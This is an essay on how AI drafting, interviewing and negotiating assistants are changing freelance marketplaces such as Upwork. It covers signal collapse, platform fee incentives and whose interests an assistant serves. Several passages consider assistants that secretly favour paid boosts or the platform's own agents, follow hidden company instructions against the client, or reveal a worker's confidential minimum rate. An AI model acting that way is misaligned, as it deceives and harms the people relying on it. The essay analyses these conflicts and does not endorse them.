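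As more letters matched their job posts, clients could learn less from a good match. Tailoring's correlation with callbacks fell by 51%, and its correlation with job offers fell by 79%. Clients relied slightly more on workers' past reviews, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 5%. This shift favors established workers over newcomers, who had a better chance of standing out when careful letters were rare.

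Most workers sent the AI's draft with little or no editing, but editing still seemed to help. When a worker spent more time than usual on a draft, that application was more likely to bring an offer. Workers may have edited more carefully when a job suited them, so editing may not explain the whole difference.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much clients valued tailored proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid between $30 and $250. Before language models spread, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Workers who put in more effort tended to write more tailored proposals and to complete the job successfully. After the models spread, clients valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

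Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signals. Workers in the top fifth for ability got 19% fewer jobs, and those in the bottom fifth got 14% more. Average wages fell by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%. Clients' gains rose by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for hiring weaker workers. In this simulation, able workers bear most of the cost, although clients lose the information.

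Able workers lose partly because they tend to need higher pay, a disadvantage once workers compete mainly on price. The simulation may overstate the effect on today's market, because it removes the signal completely and lets nothing replace it. Cui and colleagues found no clear change in overall hiring after the Bid Writer arrived. Marketplaces can also develop new ways to screen applicants, as Stafford points out in *When trusted signals collapse*.

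Reviews are a poor replacement for cover letters. According to Galdin and Silbert, the details visible on a worker's profile, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. A client's AI assistant that ignores cover letters and sorts by ratings would miss most of what clients used to learn from the letters. Asking each applicant one specific question about the job, or requesting a short work sample, might recover more of that information.

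### Clients weigh price more and skill less

Price competition seems to have grown. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork workers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They estimated how well workers' profiles and posted rates predicted the number of contracts each worker won, and how this changed after ChatGPT's release.

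Signals of skill became about 7.8% less important in the types of work most exposed to AI, relative to work with no exposure. These signals included workers' descriptions of themselves, education, past employment and ratings. Price became about 1.1% more important, and demand moved toward workers who charged less. The changes were largest at the end of the period.

Easily produced text is only one possible cause. Siddiq and Zhang favor the explanation that AI makes different workers' output more alike, so clients see less reason to pay for experience. The data cannot be used to determine how much cover letters contributed, because they include neither workers' proposals nor the order of search results. Most of the profile details come from March 2026, and workers who had closed their accounts by then are missing.

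Siddiq and Zhang's study also appears to conflict with the evidence from Freelancer.com, where clients relied more on reviews. But their 7.8% figure combines reviews with every other signal of skill, and their study continues for more than two years after the Freelancer.com data end. Clients may have turned to reviews first and to price later. Both studies suggest that experienced workers now earn less from a well-written profile than they used to.

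### AI interviews shift effort to workers

When a client interviews a worker herself, both spend the same amount of time, but an AI interview takes time mainly from the worker. Suppose a client would normally interview three of her 16 applicants for 20 minutes each. She would spend an hour, and the three workers would spend an hour in total. If an AI interviews all 16 for 20 minutes each and she reads each summary in a minute, she spends 16 minutes and the workers spend five hours and 20 minutes in total, though she still hires only one of them.

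Some of the extra time is useful, because thirteen workers who would have had no interview now get a chance to explain why they suit the job. A newcomer may benefit more from this than from a cover letter that looks like everyone else's. The interview may also give the client better information, though a worker could have an AI suggest answers as she speaks.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested the quality of AI interviews in a field experiment with 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The voice agent identified itself as an AI at the start of the interview. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision.

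| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered enough of the required topics | 39% | 42% |
| Surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. The firm's recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person.

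Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to speak to an AI, and the software had technical trouble in 7% of cases. On a marketplace that uses AI interviews instead of cover letters, these workers would need another way to apply.

The experiment shows that an AI can run a structured interview at least as well as these recruiters. It provides less evidence about the shift in effort, because it replaced the interviewer without giving clients a reason to interview many more people. The jobs were also regular employment. A customer service applicant might accept a long interview for a steady job, but a freelancer who sits through one for every $100 task could spend more time on interviews than on paid work.

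### Telling workers that AI is involved

Workers may also stay away when they learn that AI is involved. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a Stanford working paper, describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Some learned that AI was matching people with employers, some learned that a person was, and the rest weren't told. Participation was about a quarter lower in the AI group than in either of the others.

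The jobseekers' responses fitted their expectations about how good the matches would be, what information the AI would use and how many people they would have to compete with. These links were strongest among people with a background in science or technology, so the result does not look like simple fear of the unfamiliar. An AI can match far more people than a human recruiter, so a jobseeker could reasonably expect more competition.

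This does not necessarily conflict with the 78% of applicants in the Philippines who chose an AI interviewer. They had already passed a first screening and knew that a person would make the decision, and choosing the AI did not add any competitors. The people in the Stanford experiment were deciding whether to take part at all.

A platform could avoid the drop in participation by not disclosing its AI, but workers would then spend time on applications they might have skipped had they known. It could instead tell workers what they want to know, for example by saying in the invitation that an assistant invited eight people and the client will look at five of them. A worker could then judge whether applying was worth her time.

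### Who should pay to reduce congestion

Making posts or applications cost something again can discourage people who are not serious, but the cost may fall on people who did not cause the problem.

| Remedy | Who pays | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on applications | Workers | Applying for everything |
| Paid boost or badge | Workers | Claiming interest or free time that isn't real |
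| Charge for AI-written posts | Clients | Posting out of curiosity |
| Refundable deposit | Clients who abandon their posts | Ignoring applicants |
| Paid interviews | Clients | Interviewing people with little chance |

Application limits are already common. When Cui and colleagues studied Freelancer.com, workers could bid for 6 jobs a month with a free account, 50 if they paid $4.99, or 100 if they paid $8.95, which also gave them access to the AI Bid Writer. If each bid had a one in 64 chance of success, a worker who made 6 bids would have a 9% chance of winning at least one job that month, while a worker who made 100 would have a 79% chance.

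Limiting every worker to the same number of bids would reduce the competition for each job, so each bid would be more likely to succeed. If workers could pay to raise their limit, those with more money would get more chances. It would also be kinder to newcomers not to count bids toward the limit when the client abandons the job without hiring anyone.

**Paid signals** let a worker show which jobs she cares about most. LaMontagne's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* describes an experiment in which workers could boost an application by bidding platform coins for one of the top three places in a client's list of applicants. Boosting an application raised the chance of being hired by 40.8%. About four-fifths of that gain came from the higher place and one-fifth from a label showing that the worker had paid.

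The label gave clients useful information, since those who saw it were more likely to hire the same worker again later. The higher place less clearly benefits workers as a group, because moving one applicant up pushes others down. A platform could keep the label and drop the higher place. It would lose some income from bids, but workers would no longer have to outbid one another to be seen.

In a second experiment, workers could rent an "Available Now" badge for about $0.30 a week, which had no effect on their place in search results. The platform's free availability indicator had become almost useless because 88.6% of workers claimed to be available for at least 30 hours a week. Clients who could see the paid badge signed 2.6% more contracts than those who could not. At that price, nearly 40% of active workers rented the badge, though $0.30 is a larger share of income for some workers than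 for others.

Neither experiment tested a way to keep clients' posts from wasting workers' time, the problem that Wiles and Horton found. Charging workers more to apply would make that problem worse, since they would lose money as well as time on posts from clients who were never serious about hiring. Wiles instead suggests charging clients 10 cents or a dollar to use AI when they write a post, so clients who write their own would pay nothing. At the five minutes per application assumed earlier, a typical post takes up nearly an hour and a half of workers' time, and even a dollar would cover only a small part of what that time is worth. The fee might still deter clients who are merely curious.

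**A refundable deposit** could be larger without costing serious clients much. The refund should not depend on a hire, because only about one in five posts in the experiment led to a hire, even without AI. The platform could return the deposit once the client has reviewed the applications and told the applicants her decision. But a client's AI assistant could do both in seconds, so the platform would have to check that a person made the decision.

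Clients can also prove they are serious by verifying a payment method or showing how many of their past posts led to a hire. This costs them less than a deposit. New clients have no past posts, so a deposit could take the place of a record until they hire someone.

**Paid interviews** would make clients pay workers for some of their time. At $5 per interview, the client with 16 applicants would pay $80 to interview all of them or $15 to interview three, so she would have a reason to read the proposals first. Some workers might apply just to collect the fee, so the platform would have to let clients choose whom to interview. Newcomers would then lose some of the interviews that free AI screening gives them, unless the platform paid for a few.

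## The platform's own interest in who is matched

Some charges that reduce congestion also earn the platform money. Workers on Upwork already pay to bid for jobs and to be more visible to clients. The platform therefore has its own interest in who is matched, which may differ from the client's interest in the best match and the worker's interest in a fair chance.

### How a platform earns from a match

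A marketplace's *take rate* is its revenue divided by the total amount clients and workers spend there. Upwork's marketplace take rate rose from 18.3% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19.4% a year later, according to Upwork's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The total value of work and services stayed flat at $987 million, but marketplace revenue grew by 3%, mainly because of ads, other paid features and the Business Plus plan.

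| Source of income | Who pays | What earns Upwork more |
|---|---|---|
| Client fee of 5%, or 10% on Business Plus | Client | Expensive jobs and clients who upgrade |
| Worker fee of 0% to 15% | Worker | Expensive jobs, and types of work with a high fee |
| Credits for bidding | Worker | Many applications, even if nobody is hired |
| Credits for ads | Worker | Close competition to be seen |
| Subscriptions | Worker | Workers who hope that paying will improve their chances |
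| Interest and currency exchange | Both | Money held for longer, and payments in other currencies |

The client fee is two points lower for eligible clients who pay by bank transfer. The worker fee was a flat 10% until May 2025. For newer contracts, Upwork sets it according to supply and demand, including the type of project and the number of jobs available. Workers learn the rate when the contract begins, and it stays fixed. On a $1,000 job with the highest worker fee, the client pays $1,050, the worker keeps $850 and Upwork gets $200. Two designers who want the same job probably face the same rate, so this fee gives Upwork more reason to favor certain jobs than certain workers.

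Upwork's credits, called Connects, and workers' subscriptions together made up 15% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Upwork's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That is about $29 million. Revenue from ads, Connects, variable fees and Business Plus grew by 15% over the year, while total revenue fell by 2%.

When workers buy credits to apply, a job post can be profitable for the platform even if no one is hired. Suppose applying costs $1, a $200 job attracts 16 applicants, and one such post in five leads to a hire. At a combined fee of 15%, the platform can expect $6 in fees and $16 from applications. A $2,000 job would bring an expected $60 in fees, so which source brings in more depends on the size of the job. Most of Upwork's revenue comes from other sources, chiefly fees on paid work, but income from applications gives it less reason to remove clients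 who are only browsing.

The pressure to earn more from each match is growing. Upwork's revenue fell from $201.7 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Upwork, 2025) to $186 million a year later. In August 2026, the company told investors it would keep raising its take rate.

### What a boost buys

One argument for boosts, which move a worker up the client's list for a fee, is that workers know things the platform doesn't. A designer who has built two websites for dog groomers has good reason to expect a third groomer to like her work, so she can afford to bid more than someone who is guessing. Upwork similarly claims that its paid features improve matching. But a designer may also bid more because she has more savings or no other work.

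A simple example shows when selling a place pays. Adam has a relevance of 0.80 and Fay 0.75. The client hires the first designer she sees if that person suits her, and otherwise hires nobody. Let $c$ be the platform's fee from the hire, $F$ the later fees it expects from a client who is happy with the match, and $b$ the amount Fay pays for a boost. The platform earns more by putting Fay first when:

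$$b > (0.80 - 0.75)\,(c + F)$$

A $400 job with a combined fee of 15% earns the platform $60. If the client will never return, Fay can take first place from Adam by paying the platform anything over $3. If a good match leads to another $100 in fees, she must pay more than $8. With no later business, Dana (0.77) could move ahead of Carl (0.78) for just over 60 cents.

A place is therefore cheapest when two workers are almost equally relevant. The client loses little in these cases, but selling the place gives the chance to whoever can pay, while a lottery or rotation would give both workers a chance.

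A percentage fee can distort the order even without boosts. If Fay asked for $450 and the client were just as willing to hire her, the platform could expect to earn about $51 by showing her first and $48 by showing Adam first.

Banning boosts might not save workers money. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, in *Monetizing Steering*, model a monopoly marketplace that can either auction its top places or fill them by algorithm and charge a percentage fee. In a single competitive retail market, both methods let the marketplace take the full monopoly profit. Even if the algorithm picks the cheapest seller, the fees may keep prices high. In more complicated markets, either method may be the better one for consumers.

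Workers pay a percentage fee only if they get paid, but they can spend credits on applications for months and earn nothing.

Upwork does not appear to have said whether paying for a boost can help a worker enter one of Uma's shortlists. Payment could affect whom Uma invites or which replies it passes on. If it does, clients may mistake a paid place for a judgment of quality; otherwise, workers may be paying for places that some clients never look at.

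### Clients trust the platform's choice

Barach, Golden and Horton (2020), in *Steering in online markets*, tested how far a platform can influence whom clients hire. An online labor market offered some clients a money-back guarantee on workers it had selected. The guarantee strongly steered clients toward those workers but did not increase overall sales, so the selected workers probably took much of their added business from other workers.

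Clients preferred guaranteed workers because they took the platform's willingness to guarantee them as a sign that they were better than the others, not because the guarantee lowered financial risk. In a follow-up experiment, the platform recommended the workers it would have guaranteed, without offering a guarantee, and this steered clients just as effectively.

A platform that guarantees a worker loses money if the worker disappoints the client, but it loses nothing directly if it only recommended the worker. Since clients followed guarantees and recommendations equally, a platform could use their trust to sell recommendations to workers it would never guarantee. The experiment did not test this, because the platform recommended only people it would have guaranteed. Clients might also stop following recommendations if the recommended workers kept disappointing them.

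Besides moving jobs from one worker to another, steering can fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty, as Horton's earlier experiment with technical jobs suggests.

### When the platform sets both the price and the pay

Freelancers usually set their own prices and can see the platform's fee, but Uber sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing for UK drivers, which lets the gap between fare and pay vary from trip to trip, so for a given fare, Uber earns more if it finds a driver who accepts less.

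In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers from before and after the change. Drivers' pay fell, and they spent more time waiting for jobs. Uber's median share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%. Pay also became less predictable and more unequal among drivers.

These drivers chose to share their data, so they may not be typical. Other changes over the same period, such as more drivers competing for trips, could also explain some of the fall in hourly pay and the longer waits. Uber's rising share is more direct evidence about the platform's interest, because it measures how Uber and the driver divided each fare.

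Upwork has limited freedom to vary its fee, because the fee has a published maximum and the worker learns the rate at the start. But workers cannot easily check whether the rate for a given job reflects supply and demand or how much Upwork expects them to tolerate.

### When good matches pay

The platform usually does better when clients are satisfied, because satisfied clients come back. In the third quarter of 2026, the average active client had spent $5,418 on Upwork over the past year. At a take rate of about 20%, Upwork keeps roughly $1,080 of that. If a $4 boost makes such a client even 0.4 percentage points more likely to leave, the platform loses money on it within a year.

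After one bad match, a client may also hire less often from the platform's other workers. Nosko and Tadelis, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that eBay buyers may judge the whole site by a single transaction. In a controlled experiment, they prioritized better sellers, using a quality measure that buyers could not see, and showed that this could benefit the platform.

A platform can also gain from being open with workers. *The Coin of AI Has Two Sides*, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, models a gig platform whose AI gives each worker the best job available. A worker who receives a poor job may conclude that demand is low and stop working, which can cost the platform more than it earns from better matching. In those cases, the platform can do better by telling workers how much demand there is.

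The platform has more reason than any single client to give newcomers a chance, because it will collect fees on their later jobs. But it has less to gain than the market as a whole, so the platform in Cui's simulation did best with a smaller subsidy for first jobs than the market needed.

Platforms may also favor matches that are easy to manage. Barach and colleagues list customer service costs among the reasons a platform may prefer some sellers to others. A worker who never opens a dispute is cheap to support, but a ranking that rewarded this would penalize workers for reporting clients who had refused to pay.

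### When they don't

Clients cannot punish a platform for a loss they don't notice. If boosts lower the share of hired designers who suit a client from 80% to 75%, she gets one extra bad match in every 20 hires. A researcher would need to compare about 1,100 hires made with boosts to 1,100 made without them to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Most clients hire a few people and never learn whom the ranking left out.

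Clients can move to another marketplace more easily than workers, who may have to leave their ratings behind. Once a designer has built up a record, she may accept higher fees or a lower ranking rather than leave, so the platform has less reason to treat her well.

In the $1,000 example, the client and the designer could also deal directly and share the $200 that Upwork takes. Upwork's ban on exchanging contact details before a contract starts helps protect people from fraud and keeps payments in escrow, but it also makes the fee harder to avoid.

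Selling better assistants creates another conflict. Upwork includes its Uma Recruiter assistant in Business Plus, a plan that charges clients double the standard fee. The value of work on Business Plus grew by 132% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and 40% of its active clients had made their first Upwork purchase through the plan. Clients would have less reason to pay the higher fee if the ordinary plan's shortlists were equally good. Upwork therefore has a reason to withhold some of its best matching tools from clients on the ordinary plan, even if improving their shortlists would cost little.

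Workers face a similar choice when they can buy more writing help. The first designer to pay may gain an advantage over the others. Once they all pay, each is in roughly the same position as before but now pays for a subscription.

### When an outside assistant controls what the client sees

Until 2026, Upwork's restrictions kept AI agents from doing much on the site. Upwork then opened the marketplace to them, partly because it needed new ways to find clients. According to Upwork, Google now sends fewer searchers to other companies' sites, and paid search has become Upwork's largest source of new customers. Upwork therefore pays Google for visibility, much as workers pay Upwork to be more visible to clients.

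An outside assistant could reduce the value of a boost. In LaMontagne's experiment, most of the benefit of boosting came from appearing higher in the list, which matters less to software that reads the whole list. The assistant could also compare workers on Upwork, Fiverr and Malt in one conversation if all three let it search. Few clients would take the time to do this themselves, so the assistant would give rivals a better chance of winning business from a platform that charged too much or ranked workers badly.

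But the platform still controls which workers its server returns. If first place in the results loses its value, the platform could sell inclusion instead. This would be worse for workers who don't pay, because the assistant would never receive their names. The assistant could take paid placement into account among the workers it does receive if the server labeled it, which is one practical reason to disclose such conflicts of interest.

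The assistant's developer may develop the same conflict of interest as the platform. If it charged marketplaces for referrals, it would have a reason to send clients to the marketplace that paid most, and that marketplace could pass the cost on through its fees. Upwork already tracks how often AI tools mention it or refer people to it, and reports a share 18 percentage points above its closest competitor's. Those figures come from outside firms and do not measure whether the tools sent clients to the best marketplace for their jobs.

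Upwork also plans to let clients hire specialized AI agents and teams of people and agents. This could create a much stronger conflict of interest than a $4 boost. A $100 task earns Upwork at most $20 when a freelancer does it for a client on the ordinary plan. If Upwork did the task with its own agent at a cost of $10, it would keep $90. If outside developers supplied the agents and paid the same fees as workers, Upwork would earn the same either way. Its interest in recommending an agent over a person will depend largely on who owns the agents and what fees the owners pay.

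## Whose interests an assistant should serve

If Upwork's assistant recommended the company's own AI agent over a better freelancer, it might benefit Upwork while harming the client. Whether that counts as a fault depends on whom the assistant should be working for. Real estate agents, recruiters and other human go-betweens raise the same question, and most of the terms for discussing it come from those cases.

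### Loyalty, neutrality and dual agency

An assistant's principal is the party it acts for, who is not always the person typing. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent in a market, including a platform. In that sense, Upwork is Uma's principal even when Uma is helping a client.

*Loyalty* means acting for the principal's benefit, not one's own or anyone else's. The law imposes this duty on human agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent may not exploit gaps in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party unless the principal consents. A client who asks for a good designer at about €400 a day leaves a large gap, because dozens of designers may fit. A loyal assistant would choose among them by what suits the client, so it could not prefer a designer for having paid for a boost.

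An agent's duty to act in its principal's interests matters most when the principal cannot check the agent's work. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example of patients, who depend on a doctor's expertise and would be easy to exploit if doctors had no such duty. A client whose assistant has read 300 profiles and recommended three is in a similar position, because she cannot tell whether those three are the best without reading the other 297.

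*Neutrality* means favoring neither side, as a mediator does. *Dual agency* means representing both sides at once, as when one real estate agent acts for both the seller and the buyer of a house. Some US states forbid this, and others require both sides to consent. A dual agent is usually not allowed to reveal the lowest price the seller would accept or the highest price the buyer would pay, so each side gets less help with the price than its own agent could give.

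Recruiters usually work for the employer, who often pays them a percentage of the new employee's first-year salary. A staffing agency charges the client one rate, pays the worker a lower one and keeps the difference. An actor's agent, by contrast, works for the actor. Candidates sometimes mistake a friendly recruiter for their own adviser, and workers could easily do the same with an AI assistant that helps them write a proposal and later scores their interview for the client.

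### A client who would pay €500 and a worker who would accept €300

A *reservation price* is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept, as *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines it. Suppose a client would pay a designer up to €500 a day, and the designer would accept €300. Neither has told the other. At a daily rate of $p$, and ignoring fees, they gain:

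$$\text{client's gain} = 500 - p \qquad\qquad \text{worker's gain} = p - 300$$

If a client will pay up to €500 a day and a worker will accept as little as €300, any rate in between leaves both better off than no deal. Their combined gain is €200 a day, or €4,000 on a 20-day project, and the rate only determines how they divide it. An assistant that knows both limits can largely decide that division.

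### Loyalty to the client

The case for an assistant that is loyal to the client rests on four premises:

- The client gives the assistant her budget and her authority, and she cannot check most of what it does.
- She can do so safely only if the assistant will not use her information against her.
- The worker has not put herself in the assistant's hands and can turn down any offer.
- The law already protects workers from the worst treatment.

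The assistant should therefore get the client the best deal it legally can. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recommends that developers train agents to be loyal to their principal except when an action would break the law. The paper also counts it as disloyalty when a developer's own idea of harmlessness deprives the principal of a benefit.

In the example, the assistant would offer €300 or slightly more without revealing the €500. However, the lowest rate is not always the best deal, because a designer paid her minimum may leave as soon as someone offers more, and some clients want to pay well. A loyal assistant has to find out what its client wants before negotiating.

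The third premise is the weakest. The designer can turn down €300, but she cannot judge the offer well if the assistant has her minimum and she doesn't know the client's maximum. Her position is even worse if she revealed that minimum herself in an interview she had to take to be considered.

A defender of loyalty can reply that the duty does not excuse dishonesty, since a buyer's agent who lies to a seller is responsible for the lie. The assistant could also be limited to public information and what its client has told it. It would then know the €500 but have to guess the €300. This limit protects the designer only if the guess is poor, and the rates on her profile may make it quite accurate.

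Loyalty also protects clients from the platform. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes loyalty from helpfulness, because an assistant can complete a user's task and still follow a company's secret instructions to choose a worse deal.

### A neutral broker

A platform has private information from both clients and workers, and both pay it. If it used one side's information to help the other, people would soon stop trusting it with their information. Every match also needs both sides to agree, so it seems reasonable for the platform's assistant to favor neither.

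The obvious neutral rate is €400 a day, halfway between the client's maximum of €500 and the designer's minimum of €300. But if people learn that the broker splits the difference, they have a reason to misstate their limits. If the client claims a maximum of €420 and the designer is honest, the rate falls to €360. If the client claims €340 and the designer claims a minimum of €360, the broker will find no deal, and the two will lose the €200 a day they could have shared. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is possible, no voluntary bargaining rule can always avoid such losses without outside money.

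A broker can remove the reason to lie by setting the rate without asking anyone's limit. It might propose €420 because similar jobs pay that much, and ask each side only for a yes or no. Both would accept here. But if similar jobs paid €520, the client would refuse and a worthwhile deal would fall through.

Splitting the difference also preserves inequalities between workers. Suppose an equally good designer has savings and will not work for less than €400. She would get €450 from the same client, while the designer who needs the money more would get €400. Basing the rate on similar jobs avoids this, as long as those jobs paid fairly.

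An assistant that helps both the client and the designer can at most be neutral on price, since every extra euro for the designer comes from the client. Uma therefore cannot be fully loyal to everyone it helps. It cannot be fully loyal to all 16 applicants for one job either, because they are competing with each other. It could still serve interests that the client and the designer share, such as a clear job description and prompt payment.

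### A loyal assistant for each side

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) calls for agents that act only in the interests of the users who operate them. It argues that one assistant cannot be fully loyal to two sides who want different prices, and that a platform's assistant must also serve the platform. Human agents cost too much for most small jobs, but software is cheap to copy, so everyone could have their own assistant. Two good advocates should then reach a reasonable deal.

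On this view, any rate between €300 and €500 is acceptable if the two assistants bargained honestly. The rate should be near €400 if they are evenly matched and neither side has other offers.

The client's and worker's assistants may not be evenly matched. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent's performance may depend on its computing power, in which case its price could rise with the stakes. A large firm could then afford a better bargainer than a freelancer could. The firm's agent could also negotiate with many workers at once without tiring. If another equally good designer would accept €320, the client's assistant can use that to keep the rate near €320 without unusual skill.

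One reply is that even a modest assistant is better than bargaining alone against software. The platform could lend one to any worker who doesn't have one. Shahidi and colleagues call such an agent a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes bowling alleys provide, and warn that it may steer people toward what suits the platform. The worker's and client's assistants would at least need separate memories, so that the worker's €300 could not reach the client's side.

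### Minimum protections for workers

Another view starts from what anyone owes the people they deal with. A client may not lie to a worker or reject her because of her race, and using software does not give the client the right to do so. Workers also have little choice about dealing with an assistant if it is the only way to reach the client. The assistant should therefore, at a minimum, say whom it works for, tell the truth, keep confidences and not discriminate, whoever its principal is.

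These protections can be combined with any of the other views. They address a complaint that job-seekers make themselves. *Developing a Fair Online Recruitment Framework Based on Job-seekers' Fairness Concerns* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) identifies four main concerns in posts on a large Reddit forum about jobs: discrimination, biased interactions, misread qualifications and an imbalance of power.

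In the example, honesty and confidentiality alone would still allow a rate of €300. If the platform set a minimum rate of €350, the designer would gain at least €50 a day from this client, but she would lose a client who could pay only €330. Newcomers would lose most from a high minimum, because discounts are one of the few ways they can win a first job.

Clients might object to paying for an assistant that holds back on a worker's behalf. The objection has some force against a price floor, which rules out deals that both sides want, but less against an honesty requirement, which rules out only deals that depend on deception. If every client's assistant has to meet the same standards, complying doesn't put any client at a disadvantage to the others.

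The table compares the four views. The last column assumes that the designer told an assistant her minimum in confidence.

| View | Daily rate | Tell the designer about the €500? | Tell the client about the €300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the client | €300 or slightly more | Only if it helps the client | Yes, unless its use would be unlawful |
| Neutral broker | €400, or the rate for similar jobs | No | No |
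| An assistant for each side | Between €300 and €500 | Only if the client agrees | Only if the designer agrees |
| Minimum protections | At or above any floor | Not required, but no lying about it | No |

### What a percentage fee favors

None of these views supports recommending €500, but a percentage fee can give the platform a reason to recommend it. With a combined fee of 15%, the platform earns €45 a day at a rate of €300, €60 at €400 and €75 at €500. If the platform were certain of a deal, it would earn most by telling the designer to hold out for €500.

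A higher rate may make the client less likely to hire. Suppose a designer has a 95% chance of being hired at €400 a day and a 70% chance at €500. A platform that takes a 15% fee can expect €57 a day from the lower rate and €52.50 from the higher one. A percentage fee therefore gives the platform a reason to favor high rates when the deal is safe and quick agreement when it is not, and neither necessarily suits the client or the designer.

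The same problem arises when a client pays her assistant's supplier a percentage of the rate, since the supplier earns more when she pays more. Paying the supplier a share of her savings would push the rate toward €300. An agency that can bill the client €500 and pay the designer €300 has the strongest interest, because it keeps the entire €200 difference. A flat fee gives the assistant's supplier no direct interest in the rate.

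### What the assistant may reveal

If the platform's assistant tells the client that the designer "may be flexible," it has revealed most of what she told it in confidence, even if it never states a number. A confidentiality rule therefore has to cover the assistant's advice as well as the figures it repeats.

An assistant can also reveal information by declining to answer. Suppose the designer asks the client's assistant whether €320 is the most the client can pay. The assistant may not lie, but it may decline to answer. If it declines only when the true answer is no, the designer will learn that a refusal means the client can pay more. So it has to decline every time, even when a truthful yes would help its client.

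Assistants can also let people ask questions they would otherwise avoid. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a job-seeker who wants to know about maternity leave but fears that asking will count against her. Both sides could instruct their assistants in advance to go through every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers. This works only if the employer never learns which answers the job-seeker wanted. A freelancer could use the same method to ask what happens if she falls ill during a project.

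### What AI developers' rules say

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, *operators*, who build products on Claude, and *users*, who talk to it. Other people and AI agents in a conversation, including the other party to a negotiation, are non-principals. Anthropic wants Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but not to represent that party's interests. In the example, a client's assistant built on Claude could offer €320 and refuse to disclose the client's limit, but it could not claim that €320 was the limit.

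An assistant can be loyal to the client while giving other people a minimum level of protection. This approach is harder to apply to a worker whom the assistant interviews, because she talks to it as a user does but it is working for the client. If she counts as a user, Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to her long-term wellbeing. If she does not, Claude still owes her honesty and consideration but does not have to help her get the job. A marketplace could avoid the confusion by telling both the model and the worker what her role is.

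Anthropic wants Claude to follow unusual instructions from a business that deploys it if they plausibly have a legitimate reason and carry little risk of harm. A marketplace might argue that an instruction to favor workers who pay for boosts meets this test, but following it would conflict with loyalty to the client.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the goal of preventing "serious harm to users or others," and *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats it. Those others include workers, but being offered a low rate or left off a shortlist probably falls short of serious harm. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the main changes concerned teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can do.

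Honesty and consideration help the workers an assistant talks to. They do little for a worker it never contacts.

### When stronger assistants bargain with weaker ones

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested loyal assistants for both buyers and sellers in a market for real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their assistants then traded for them on Slack, without consulting them, in four parallel versions of the market. Two versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People carried out the deals from only one version, in which the assistants made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

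For the same item, a seller represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each advantage was roughly 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, with the same buyer and seller both times. If the same percentages applied to a day rate of €400, a better assistant would be worth about €50 a day.

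People did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A freelancer with a weak assistant may likewise not know that she is losing money.

The participants were colleagues trading small items, so they were probably gentler than a firm buying labor would be. One man's assistant in the experiment bought him the same snowboard he already owned, which showed that a loyal assistant also needs good information.

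*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' price reductions differed by only 2.6%. On a labor marketplace the worker is the seller, so a weak assistant would cost the worker more than it would cost the client. But Project Deal found similar effects on both sides, so this is unsettled.

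A stronger model does not always get the better price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and price. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but how they divided the gains depended heavily on which company had made each model. The table applies the buyer's share to the €200 in the example.

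| Models | Buyer's share of the gains | Equivalent daily rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on both sides | 40% | €420 |
| Google on both sides | 50% | €400 |
| Alibaba on both sides | 70% | €360 |
| Alibaba's best model selling to another company's | 73% | €354 |

The difference between the highest and lowest rates would cost the designer €1,320 over 20 days. Rates in hiring could be quite different, because the test involved goods, not labor. But the result weakens the assumption that two capable advocates will settle near the midpoint, since Alibaba's best model was very capable and still gave away most of the gains when selling.

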